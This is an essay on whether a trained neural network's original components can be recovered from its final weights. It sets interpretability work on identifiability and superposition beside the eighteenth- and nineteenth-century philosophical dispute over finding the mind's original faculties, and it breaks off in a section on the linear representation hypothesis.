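# Recovering what a neural network started with from its trained state: feature decomposition and its limits

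## What a network starts with and what is left after training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer gives the weights starting values, usually random, and a training procedure then changes them gradually until the function does something useful, such as predicting the next word of a text. Feature decomposition is a family of methods for splitting the trained network into parts that people can study one at a time. These methods raise the question of how much those parts reveal about the components the network developed from. Philosophers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries argued over a similar question, whether anyone could identify the mind's original faculties by studying the mind of an adult. The question is easier for networks in one respect, because someone could have saved a copy of the starting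 weights.

### From starting weights to end state

A network's architecture is the fixed plan that specifies how many layers it has, how many units (neurons) are in each layer, and which calculations connect them. The weights set the strengths of the connections. When an input arrives, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up, and usually passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers computed inside the network are its activations. After training, only the activations change from one input to the next.

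Training needs an objective, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. This score is called the loss. The usual way to lower it is gradient descent, which computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

A network with a single weight, f(x) = w·x, is enough to illustrate training. Suppose the correct output is 6 when the input is 1, and the loss is the squared error (w − 6)², whose slope is 2(w − 6). If w starts at 1, the slope is −10, and a downhill step of one tenth of the slope takes w to 2. The next two steps take it to 2.8 and 3.44, and after fifty steps w is within 0.0001 of 6. If w starts at 11, the first three steps take it to 10, 9.2 and 8.56, and after fifty steps it is also within 0.0001 of 6. For practical purposes, the two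 runs end at the same weight, so the starting weight can't be recovered from the trained network. This example doesn't establish whether larger networks lose their starting values as completely.

A language model differs from this toy mainly in size. It has billions of weights, and training feeds it text in small batches, usually in random order. A number called the seed fixes the random choices of a run, including the starting weights, so anyone with the seed, the training code and the same software could regenerate them. Developers sometimes save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. The end state is the final weights and the activations and outputs they produce. The training history is everything that led to the end state, including the starting weights, the data and their order, the objective, the learning rule and the states in between.

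Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms after training.

### Three things an investigator may want to recover

An investigator may want to identify the parts the network uses now, the parts it had at the start, or the parts and influences that appeared and then disappeared during training. Identifying one of these does not necessarily identify the others.

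Decomposition methods try to identify the parts that a trained network uses now. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers break a network into simpler components, propose a role for each, and test it. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most work in the field answers "what computations does this model perform?" and leaves aside why those computations developed. They would rather treat a model as a snapshot of that development.

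A network starts with slots, which its architecture supplies, and random values that fill them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, some of these slots are attention heads, units that move information between positions in a text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the heads in a layer as interchangeable before training and taking on distinct jobs only as training proceeds. The slots are trivial to recover because the architecture comes with the finished network, but the initial random values are not. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that, even without training, suitable random one-layer networks make the logical AND of every pair of inputs readable from their activations. Nothing in such a network uses these ANDs, so anyone asking what it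 "had" at the start needs to decide whether to count them.

Grokking is the clearest case of parts that form during training and later disappear. Researchers train a small network on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). The network early on reproduces its training examples but fails on new ones, and it begins to answer the new ones only after much more training. According to Barez and colleagues, a general method for the task grows gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers, and training later removes the memorising components. Someone who examines only the finished network therefore finds the general method but not the memorising components. Other parts remain after they stop being useful. Biderman and colleagues give the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond to one class of output. Researchers thought these neurons were promising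 units of explanation until they found that the neurons harmed performance and were remnants of early training.

Inferring the original parts from the present ones therefore requires a further assumption. It might be that parts keep their identity through training, that some quantity stays fixed while the weights change, or that the investigator knows the data and the learning rule well enough to work backwards. No decomposition method provides such an assumption by itself, and the first already looks doubtful as a general rule. Barez and colleagues report that the components that carry out an algorithm can change while the algorithm persists, and that the directions that represent particular features keep drifting for a time after their meanings have settled.

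### What an investigator can see

How much an investigator can recover depends on what they have access to. With access only to behaviour, they can choose inputs and read outputs. Access to activations adds the numbers computed inside the network on those inputs, and full access adds the weights. The weights and architecture are enough to compute the activations and outputs for any input. Inferring the weights from recorded activations is harder, because the recordings cover only the inputs that someone ran, and a weight that had no effect on the activations for those inputs cannot be inferred from them.

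Policy documents call roughly these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they define the terms differently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access means a limited view of internals such as activations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs and prompts from a deployed system but no internals, while a white-box investigator has the weights, checkpoints, training data and training configuration. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts activations, weights and architecture as white-box, and puts training data and training details in a separate category, "outside-the-box". This scheme is the most useful here because it separates a network's final state from its training history, and a person can have all the weights without any record of how they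 got their values.

This is the normal situation for outsiders. Most publicly released models are open-weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), meaning that developers release the weights but not the training code or datasets. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria, all concerning pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. None of the 27 open-weight releases met either the criterion for training code or the one for replicable data. On average, they met about 5 of the 24 criteria, while the 14 releases with open code and data met about 16. The gap is partly a matter of definition, because openness of code and data was used both to group the releases and to score them.

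Disclosure also does not reliably improve from one release to the next. Islam and Zaman made 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same model family, and found that the score fell in 11 and rose in 6. The report on Meta's first Llama model listed its data sources and the proportion drawn from each, but the later Llama reports they examined gave no equivalent breakdown. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that models whose training data were disclosed and available fell from 79.3 per cent of sampled downloads up to 2022 to 39.8 per cent in 2025. Developers may well have the missing records themselves. Some models are exceptions, such as Pythia, a set of language models trained on a public body of text and released with intermediate checkpoints. Much of what researchers know about training histories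 comes from models of this kind, which are not the most capable or the most widely used.

### Two weights and one product

The gap between what a network does and what it contains already appears with two weights. Let

f(x) = a·b·x.

The network multiplies the input x by the weight b, which gives the activation b·x, and then by the weight a, which gives the output. Suppose the trained network has a = 3 and b = 2, so it multiplies every input by 6. An investigator who sees only inputs and outputs learns that ab = 6. Further queries add nothing, because every pair (a, b) with that product, such as (3, 2), (6, 1), (12, ½) or (−3, −2), gives the same outputs. An investigator who can read the weights sees a and b directly. In a network this small, activations would also be enough, because an input of 1 produces an activation of 2, which gives b, and the output then gives a.

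The technical word for what is at stake is identifiability. Write θ for the weights of a network and O(θ) for everything an investigator can observe about it. A quantity q(θ) is identifiable from those observations if

O(θ) = O(θ′) implies q(θ) = q(θ′),

allowing for differences that do not matter. So two networks that look the same to the investigator must agree on the quantity. From the behaviour of the two-weight network the product ab is identifiable, and a and b separately are not. The order of the neurons in a layer is the standard example of a difference that does not matter: swap two neurons along with all their connections, and the network computes exactly what it did before.

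Large networks have even more freedom to change their weights without changing their output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes this freedom in the layer of a language model that turns words into lists of numbers. If any invertible linear transformation M is applied to those lists and its inverse M⁻¹ to the weights that come next, the model behaves identically, although every coordinate in between has changed. In the two-weight network, M is a single number, so doubling b and halving a leaves the output the same. A ReLU between two layers removes some of this freedom, but neurons can still be reordered and each can be rescaled by a positive factor.

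Full access to the weights establishes that the finished pair is (3, 2), but it does not yet establish anything about the starting pair (a₀, b₀). What can be recovered about the starting pair depends on how gradient descent changes two weights that multiply each other.

### Three features in two dimensions

Knowing every weight also leaves open how to divide a network into meaningful parts. Researchers most often look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" without firmly committing to any. In practice, researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has two neurons, its activations on any input are two numbers, which give the coordinates of a point on a plane. A feature is a direction on that plane, and the further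 the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

Often an arrow doesn't lie along the axis of one neuron, and a single neuron responds to several unrelated features. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Sometimes the features are mixed only because of the choice of axes. For example, if two features lie on the axes of two neurons and both arrows are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron now responds to both features. The arrows are still at right angles, so turning them back separates the features with nothing lost.

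Superposition is the harder case, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. No rotation can then put all the arrows at right angles. Shi and colleagues illustrate it with three arrows of length 1 on a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart like the spokes of a wheel:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

The network stores a set of feature values by multiplying each arrow by its feature's value and adding the results. It reads a feature back by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's arrow, then applying a ReLU, which turns negative readings into zero. Each arrow has an overlap of −½ with each of the others, so an active feature disturbs the readings of the other two. The arithmetic for features that are either off or at strength 1 is as follows.

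| Active features | Stored point | Readings along w₁, w₂, w₃ | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature that is active alone exactly, because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. It recovers two active features at half strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel and produce the same activations as an input with no features, so no method of reading the activations can tell those two inputs apart.

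The arrangement works as long as features are rarely active together, and Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list x of feature values into a shorter list h = Wx and to rebuild it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where the columns of the matrix W are the arrows and b is a set of constants. The loss was the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature. With five features, two dimensions and every feature active most of the time, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90 per cent it stored all five, in a pentagon. Interference between features raises the loss, but rare features are seldom active together, so storing an extra one still lowers the loss overall.

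In these experiments the researchers chose the features themselves and could read the arrows off W. Someone studying a trained language model has the stored points and must work out the arrows without knowing how many there are. Shi and colleagues treat this as a different problem from reading values along known arrows, and it needs stronger assumptions. Sparse autoencoders address it by rewriting activations as sums of a few entries from a long learned list of directions.

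Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it. Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own, and some neurons still became polysemantic. The random starting weights happened to link several features to the same neuron, and the pressure towards sparse activity during training kept them linked. A neuron may therefore respond to two unrelated things because the network has too few dimensions or because of chance in its starting weights, and its responses alone do not show which.

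## The philosophers' dispute over finding the mind's original faculties

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister who became a professor of philosophy, wanted to study the mind as anatomists study the body, by taking it apart. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), he looked for the mind's "original" powers and principles, those that people have by nature rather than from experience or education. Philosophers argued for another hundred years about whether examining an adult's mind could reveal them, and the linguist Noam Chomsky revived a version of the question in the twentieth century.

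The main case in dispute was most people's belief that trees and tables exist outside the mind, whether or not anyone is looking. In 1739 David Hume had argued that nothing justifies this belief. As Derek Brookes explains in his introduction to the critical edition of Reid's *Inquiry*, Hume started from the accepted theory that the mind is in direct contact only with its own sensations. Sensations are nothing like the objects that people take them to reveal, and they might have been the same if no objects existed, so nobody can infer the objects from them. Reid agreed that this conclusion followed from the theory, but he rejected the theory. He thought the belief in external objects was part of human nature rather than a product of reasoning, and that it needed no more defence than the trust in reasoning on which Hume himself relied. This defence depended on the belief being original, and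 would fail if the belief turned out to be a habit acquired in infancy, although the belief could still be true.

### Reid's chemist

Reid acknowledged that the mind's original faculties are hard to find. An anatomist can dissect many bodies, of all ages and conditions, and see clearly in one what is obscure in another, but someone studying the mind can look closely only at his own. He has to guess at other people's minds from outward signs, which he interprets by what he finds in himself. Reid also thought that minds differ from one another more than the members of any other species do. In his view, some powers, such as those people share with animals, develop fully on their own, while others begin only as seeds, which training may perfect, distort or wipe out. So a power missing from an adult may still have been there at the start.

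The task is harder still because by the time people can reflect, habit, association and abstraction have already mixed their original notions together. Reid compares the mind to an apothecary or chemist who mixes, dissolves and evaporates natural materials until they look so different that it is hard to tell what they were, and harder to turn them back. Adults cannot remember the mixing, because it happened through instinct and habit before they could reason. Reid wished for a complete history of what passes through a child's mind from birth to the age of reason, which would be "a treasure of natural history", worth more than every philosophical system so far. He thought it was out of reach, since reflection is the only instrument for observing the mind and people develop it too late to observe the process.

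Reid still believed that a cautious adult could "unravel his notions and opinions" until he reached the simple principles of his constitution, which only God's will could explain. The comparison with chemistry is consistent with this hope, since chemists can sometimes recover an ingredient from a mixture, but it doesn't show when to stop. An idea that an analyst can't break down further may be original, or the analyst may not be good enough. Reid partly concedes this when he advises inquirers to stop where they lose the thread, since "a quicker eye" may one day follow it further. His successors needed a way to tell an original principle from a very old habit.

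### Cousin's order of work and Hamilton's test

In his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke set out to find the origin of the ideas that a person notices in his own mind, and traced them all to sensation and to the mind's observation of its own workings. The French philosopher Victor Cousin thought Locke had misdirected the inquiry by asking where ideas come from before studying what they are, and without ever drawing up a proper inventory of them. McCosh quotes and largely endorses this complaint in *An Examination of Mr. J. S. Mill's Philosophy* (1866). It is a reasonable worry, because a theorist who has already decided that the idea of duty must come from sensations will be tempted to notice only as much of it as sensations could supply.

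Someone could follow this advice about the order of work without any view about origins. Cousin went further, treating a description of the adult mind as a claim about its beginnings. He held that a person who examines his present states of mind, and separates out every ingredient that he can't analyse into anything simpler, has reached the primary truths from which all his other knowledge comes.

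Sir William Hamilton (1788–1856), the Edinburgh professor who edited Reid's works, supplied a test to go with the claim. He compared consciousness to a witness, and distinguished the fact that it gives testimony from the truth of that testimony. Someone looking at a table can doubt without contradiction that there is a table outside him, but he can't doubt that there seems to be one. Hamilton thought that in every act of perception people are aware at once of a self and of something other than the self, and he took this pairing to be original. His test for an original belief was necessity, meaning that it is impossible not to think it. He said that only this distinguishes original beliefs from the effects of generalisation and custom.

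Hamilton warned that philosophers mistake generalisations from experience for native truths, and he accused Cousin of appealing to facts "which consciousness never knew". Cousin had found in every act of consciousness the finite, the infinite and a relation between them, but Hamilton could find only the finite. Hamilton also rejected Reid's view that memory gives immediate knowledge of the past. Three able philosophers had thus examined their own minds carefully and reached different conclusions about what they found there. Hamilton's own view of vision also conflicts with common belief. He held that people see only light in contact with the eye, not the sun itself, and that each observer therefore sees a different sun. Almost everyone believes, as firmly as they believe in tables, that they see the sun itself and that others see the same one.

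### Mill's argument against reading origins off the adult

In *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), John Stuart Mill argued that no amount of inspecting the adult mind could settle what was original in it. Mill was an associationist, one of the philosophers who explained most of the mind's contents by a few laws about how one idea comes to call up another. He also had political reasons for the attack, though his argument does not depend on them. According to Ryan's *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy* (1979), Mill believed that the doctrine of original intuitions exempted every long-standing, strongly felt belief from justification, so long as people had forgotten where it came from, and that this protected bad institutions. Ryan doubts that philosophy and politics lined up so neatly, since Hamilton was a liberal who wanted to abolish the Oxford colleges.

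Mill argues that a person can tell from introspection that he has a certain belief now, and how hard he finds it to think otherwise, but not that he had the belief from the beginning. That would follow only if every mental process that is now quick and effortless had always been so, and sight is a counterexample. An adult looking at two fields sees at once which is farther off, yet most philosophers of Mill's day agreed that people learn to see distance by connecting what the eye receives with movement and touch. Nobody can detect this learning by attending to the experience.

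Hamilton meant his test to get past this by checking whether people can give the belief up, as well as whether they have it. Mill objected that if philosophers are arguing about a belief, some of them evidently don't find it necessary, so the test can't settle the argument. He also objected that even if nobody could give up a belief, the cause might be a strong association. When two impressions have always come together since infancy, a person may become unable to think of one without the other. People once found it impossible to believe in the Antipodes, where men would stand upside down relative to them, but they later came to believe in it. Mill thought the history of science was full of such cases. Hamilton had called it idle to ask how people acquired the notion of extension, the property of taking up space, because nobody can imagine having been without it. But the laws of association,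 which Hamilton accepted, would make the earlier state unimaginable even if everyone had passed through it.

Examining an infant's first consciousness, as it receives its first impressions from outside, would settle the matter directly, because whatever was present then would be original. Nobody can do this, since infants can't report what they experience and adults can't remember it. By the time memory begins, the earliest associations, which are also the firmest, have already formed. We can inspect only consciousness as it is now, with its first contents under "a mountainous heap of acquired notions and perceptions".

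The proof therefore has to be indirect. Mill says it must show that the belief exists and that people could not possibly have acquired it. Hardly anyone disputes that the beliefs in question exist, so the proof depends almost entirely on ruling out acquisition. Mill could find no place in Hamilton's writings where Hamilton had tried to do this. If anyone can point to a way experience might have produced the belief, whoever calls it original has to examine that possibility and disprove it.

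Mill therefore reverses Cousin's order of work. He would start with mental facts that everyone admits are acquired and find out how people acquire them. He would then see how many of the beliefs that seem original might have arisen in the same ways, before memory began. Original elements can be found only as what is left over, which he called "residual phenomena". Mill regarded this as the ordinary practice of physical science and called it the Method of Residues, in which one subtracts from an effect whatever the known causes account for and attributes the remainder to the causes that are left. For example, if a full jar weighs 900 grams and the empty jar weighs 300, the contents weigh 600.

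### The idea of space

Both sides treated extension as the test case. Reid and his follower Dugald Stewart had been willing to let the whole question of matter depend on it, because they were confident that nobody could build the idea of extension out of sensations. Mill replied with a theory he took mainly from Alexander Bain, a professor at Aberdeen.

Suppose a person touches two small objects, A and B, one with each hand. The two sensations occur together, as a colour and a smell might, but nothing about them is spatial yet. Now the person moves one hand from A to B. The movement produces a series of muscular feelings, which lasts longer at the same level of effort if B is farther away. According to the theory, when people speak of a space between A and B, they originally mean only that some series of muscular feelings has to come between touching one and touching the other, and a greater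 distance is a longer series. Sight then takes in many points almost at once, which hides the idea's origin in a sequence.

Hamilton had posed a dilemma for Thomas Brown's earlier version of the theory. If the muscular feelings follow one another only in time, they can't yield the idea of space, because duration isn't extension. If they already appear spread out in space, the theory assumes the idea it was supposed to produce. Mill replied that the feelings do follow one another only in time, and that Brown claimed the mind builds length in space out of length in time, helped by the knowledge that two touches can be simultaneous. He also suggested that a metaphysician blind from birth might provide evidence to decide the matter. Such a person has to explore a line part by part, so he ought to find the theory far less strange than sighted people do.

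The blind metaphysician would probably not settle anything, because an inborn sense of space might organise touch as readily as sight, and a blind person would then have it too. Ryan finds Mill's account of space awkward as a hypothesis about how minds develop, and even more awkward as philosophy in the current sense. Mill's argument against Hamilton survives these doubts, because it needs only a possible route from sensations to the idea of space. That is enough to show that Hamilton has not proved the idea original, but Mill still had to show that infants actually acquire it that way.

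### Mental chemistry

The subtraction with the jar works because weights add up. Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), had already argued that ideas often don't combine this way. He lists three laws of association. Similar ideas tend to call each other up, as do ideas of things often experienced together or in immediate succession. Greater intensity can strengthen an association as much as greater frequency. When a group of ideas has occurred together often enough, they sometimes blend into what seems like a single idea. Mill compares this with showing the eye the seven colours of the spectrum in rapid succession, which produces a sensation of white even though the colours themselves are not white.

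The same distinction applies to ideas. The idea of an orange consists of the ideas of a colour, a shape, a taste and a smell, because anyone who thinks about an orange can find them there. Mill was sure that the idea of extension arose from feelings of muscular resistance, but nobody can find those feelings in it. He called this process mental chemistry, in which simple ideas generate a complex one rather than compose it.

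Mental chemistry answers an obvious objection to associationism, that the idea of space feels nothing like the muscular effort it supposedly comes from, because a product need not resemble its ingredients. But it also makes it much harder to work back from the product to the ingredients. Cousin hoped that an adult could pick them out by attending closely, which would work only if they were still recognisable in the product. Otherwise, the only way to learn that certain ideas generate another is to observe them doing so. Mill remarks that a chemist can't deduce the properties of sulphuric acid from those of oxygen and sulphur. Subtracting the share of known causes from the result is also harder, because when causes combine in this way it may make no sense to ask which portion of the result belongs to each.

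David Hartley and Mill's father, James Mill, had tried to derive beliefs, emotions and decisions from simple sensations. Mill saw that they had shown at most that the supposed ingredients occur wherever the complex state does. To establish a cause, he wanted to compare two situations that differ only in the factor under test, a procedure he called the Method of Difference. One such experiment would associate an action that somebody regards as indifferent with the right kind of hateful or disgusting ideas, then check whether he comes to disapprove of it morally. Mill thought that he very probably would, but admitted that nobody had run such experiments precisely enough. He also admitted that associationists had not offered even a plausible hypothesis for animal instincts or the corresponding part of human nature, so these remained after he subtracted what association could explain.

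### McCosh on what introspection is still needed for

The Scottish philosopher James McCosh agreed with Mill that consciousness reveals only the present state of the mind and can't show whether that state is original or derived. He also thought that Hamilton's appeals to consciousness were often hasty. But he complained that Mill, in showing that introspection has limits, had left readers with the impression that it can do nothing.

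Mill's method relies on introspection twice. To derive the idea of duty from sensations, a person must know exactly what that idea contains, and must also know what sensations are like and how association works. McCosh could see no way to learn either except by people observing their own minds, with help from memory and from what other people say and do. He required an explanation to account for everything in the idea, and to credit the ingredients with no more than they are known to possess. He accused the associationists of breaking both rules, like alchemists who produced gold only when someone had already put gold in the retort.

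McCosh's best example is Martinus Scriblerus, a comic character who had never seen a lord mayor without a fur gown and a gold chain and so could not think of one without the other. Yet Martin did not conclude that mayors and gowns had always gone together and could never be parted. McCosh argued that association explains why one idea follows another, which is different from judging that two things must go together. Mill could answer that Martin's association was weak, formed late and from a few occasions, and that one formed in infancy and never broken might well feel like necessity. Neither man had evidence about how an association that strong would feel.

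McCosh also thought that Mill had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Chemists treat hydrogen as an element until someone decomposes it, and nobody asks them to prove that this could never happen. By the same reasoning, an idea that Mill fails to break down should count as original, at least provisionally. Such provisional conclusions are sometimes overturned. Lavoisier's 1789 list of simple substances included lime and magnesia, which Humphry Davy decomposed in 1808. A more serious problem with the comparison is that failing to split an idea shows only that it is simple, as far as anyone can tell, and not that it was there at the beginning. If mental chemistry happens at all, an acquired idea can also look simple on inspection.

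McCosh preferred to rely on tests rather than on the burden of proof. He accepted a truth as original if it was self-evident, necessary and universal, such as the axiom that two straight lines can't enclose a space. Mill's objection about association applies again to the test of necessity. But McCosh also said that such convictions are as strong in early youth as in later life, a claim about development that someone could check by studying children. Mill replied to McCosh in a later edition and, when McCosh published a rejoinder, judged that it added little of value.

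One of McCosh's remarks raises a problem that neither he nor Mill pursued. If people discover the laws of association by observing themselves, they discover them in adults, or at the youngest in children who can talk. Mill then extrapolates the laws to infancy, a period nobody can observe. His reasoning isn't circular, because an adult can form a new association and notice both the beginning and the end of the process. But infants may learn in ways that adults have lost. Mill's subtraction would not remove anything they acquired in those ways, so it would remain in the residue and appear to be original.

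### James's denial that mental states are compounds

The American psychologist William James rejected mental chemistry altogether. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he asks the reader to imagine telling each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely the men stand together, and however hard each thinks of his word, there will be no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere. James argues that the same is true of a hundred feelings. Each remains what it was, and if a feeling of the whole group appears, it is a new, hundred-and-first feeling. The hundred might be the signal for its creation, by some "curious physical law", but they would not be inside it, and nobody could deduce it from them or them from it.

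James argued that chemistry doesn't support the view that feelings can mix to form new ones. Hydrogen and oxygen are still present in water in a new arrangement, and the "new properties" of water are this arrangement's effects on other things, such as the sense organs. Every combination he knew of was an effect on something other than the parts combined. He also asked why, if feelings could mix, people didn't combine a feeling of red with a feeling of green and find out by introspection whether the result was yellow.

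The philosopher Herbert Spencer had a better case than most for mental compounds. A listener hears taps separately at rates up to about sixteen a second, and as a continuous tone at higher rates. Spencer concluded that the tone, though it seems simple, is made of many small feelings. James replied that the fusion could just as well happen in the nerves. As the impulses pass from cell to cell, their number may fall until a single slow process in the brain produces a single feeling. If so, the small feelings never existed. An experience can therefore have a complicated cause without any simpler experiences in its past, in which case it has no original mental ingredients to find.

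James is closer to Mill on one point than he sounds, since Mill had already said that simple ideas generate a complex one without remaining in it. They disagreed about the starting point. James maintained that nobody ever had a simple sensation by itself. He wrote that consciousness is, from birth, of a "teeming multiplicity" of objects and relations, and that the sensations philosophers call simple are picked out only later, by attention. If he was right, someone who analysed an adult's experience into simple sensations would have mistaken some of the latest products of development for the earliest. This suggestion damages Cousin's position, but James had no more access to a newborn's consciousness than Mill had.

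James's argument also covers only states that people feel. He allowed that every subject a person learns changes the brain, so an investigator could hope to find traces of a person's history there even if the person's experience held none.

### Chomsky and the child's evidence

Noam Chomsky changed the kind of evidence under discussion. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) and elsewhere, he asked what a child must start with to get from the language it hears to what adults know. He called this adult knowledge competence, to distinguish it from actual speech, with its slips and hesitations. Competence normally lets adults understand and judge indefinitely many sentences they have never met. Children hear only a finite sample of speech, some of it broken off or garbled, and get little systematic correction. If this evidence does not single out the adult grammar, and children learn it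 anyway, they must start with something that narrows the choice. Chomsky later called this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

English questions are the standard illustration. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", and a child might infer from such pairs either a rule that moves the first "is" to the front or a rule that moves the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give the same result for short sentences like this one, but different results for longer ones such as "The dog that is barking is hungry". Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", and moving the main one gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" Adults accept only the second question. Chomsky argued that children don't go through a stage of trying the simpler, first-"is" rule, even though a person might hardly ever hear the sentences that tell the rules apart. He concluded that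 children are disposed from the start to look for rules that depend on the structure of a sentence and not merely on its word order. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted thirty children between three and five to ask such questions. The children made plenty of mistakes, such as saying "is" twice, but none of them formed a question by moving the first "is".

However, the initial state can't contain the rules of English, because a child of any ancestry learns whatever language is spoken around it. The initial state must be specific enough to make up for what the evidence lacks, but general enough to fit every human language.

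This is Mill's method of subtraction. Both men take the adult state, remove what experience could have supplied, and attribute the remainder to the original mind. Chomsky also tries to supply what Mill could not find in Hamilton, an argument that people could not have acquired the item in question. He argues from the shortage of information in what the child hears, whereas Hamilton had argued from how the belief feels to the adult. Unlike Hamilton's belief, the remainder Chomsky finds is a restriction on the rules a learner will consider, and nobody need ever have been conscious of it.

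Empiricists have replied that Chomsky underestimates what the child has to work with. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz searched collections of text for the supposedly missing questions and found examples, which they took as a sign that children probably hear some too. Julie Legate and Charles Yang answered in the same year that such questions are too rare in recorded speech to young children to explain how early and how reliably children get the rule right. The learner may also be more capable than Chomsky assumed. In 2011 Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier applied a statistical learning procedure to speech addressed to one child. It ranked grammars with nested phrases above grammars that treat a sentence as a string of words, even though the speech contained none of the critical questions. The procedure did not start empty, since the researchers had given it both kinds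 of grammar and a preference for simple ones, but it had no built-in commitment to nested phrases. Chomsky's argument was supposed to establish that children have such a commitment.

Even where the argument succeeds, we learn more from it about the size of the gap than about what fills it. Chomsky himself has described the initial state in quite different ways, though the main facts about adult speakers did not change much. In the 1960s he described it as a rich framework for writing rules, in the 1980s as a set of fixed principles with switches for the child to set, and later as little more than a single operation for combining words and phrases.

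### The premises behind the inferences

A little notation makes it easier to see what each philosopher takes for granted. Let S be the mind's starting state, E its experience, and L the process of development that turns them into the adult state A:

A = L(S, E).

Everyone in the dispute wanted to know the starting state S and could examine A, more or less well. Different starting states can lead to the same A if the experience E or the process L differs, so inferring S from A requires a premise about E or L that comes from a source other than A.

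Reid and Cousin need L to leave the original ingredients intact, so that a careful analysis of A ends with what was in S. They also need a way to tell when the analysis is complete. Hamilton does not need a complete analysis, but he has to assume that experience can never produce a belief that people are unable to give up. His premise is the weakest of these, because association seems able to produce something very like such a belief.

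Mill's inference depends on knowing L. The known ways of acquiring beliefs must be the only ways, or nearly so, and they must have worked in infancy as they do in adults. It must also be possible to separate what experience contributed from what was there already, which his own mental chemistry makes uncertain. Because these conditions are hard to meet, his method is better at showing that a belief is not original than at confirming that one is. Each new discovery about learning may shrink the residue, and McCosh's provisional elements are open to revision in the same way.

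Chomsky needs a correct description of A, a limit on E, and a limit on what a learner without the special endowment could extract from E. The last is the hardest to defend because it covers every learning procedure anyone might think of, including those nobody has tried. In his account, much of L belongs to S anyway, so his disagreement with empiricists becomes one about how specialised the learner's equipment is, rather than whether the learner has any.

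An investigator who has a neural network's starting weights, data and training code can do what Reid and Mill could only wish for. He can examine the network before training begins, and he can rerun the training with one thing changed, which is Mill's Method of Difference. Someone who has only the finished weights is much closer to Cousin's position, but has the advantage of being able to measure A exactly.

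## The view that trained networks contain real features which can be found in their activations

Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability view trained networks much as Cousin viewed the adult mind. They think a network represents its inputs with a large but definite set of features, that its activations are mixtures of these features, and that the right analysis can undo the mixing. They also have mathematical reasons to expect the analysis to have only one answer.

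### The linear representation hypothesis

The view rests on the linear representation hypothesis. Let x be an input, such as a sentence, and let f(x) be the list of d numbers that one layer of the network computes from it. The hypothesis is that

f(x) = A·z(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M.

M is the number of features. zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in the input, for example how much the sentence is about tennis, and it is zero if the feature is absent. Each aᵢ is the direction of feature i, an arrow in the space of activations, and the matrix A lists all M arrows. (In the previous section, A stood for the adult state of the mind.) The activations are therefore a sum of arrows, each scaled by the strength of its feature.

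M is much larger than d, so the features are in superposition. But z(x) is sparse, meaning that at most a small number K of its entries are nonzero on any input. For example, a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon involves tennis, two players, a championship and England, but almost none of the other things a text could be about.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one: that activations are a sum of feature arrows scaled by their strengths, and that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover each feature's strength. Suppose the arrow for "cat" is (1, 0) and the arrow for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). A text with cat at strength 2 and happy at strength 1 produces the activations (2.6, 0.8). Measuring along the cat arrow gives 2.6 instead of 2 because the happy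 arrow points partly in the same direction. The weights (1, −0.75) give the correct value, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, because they cancel the happy arrow's contribution. So the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that represents it.

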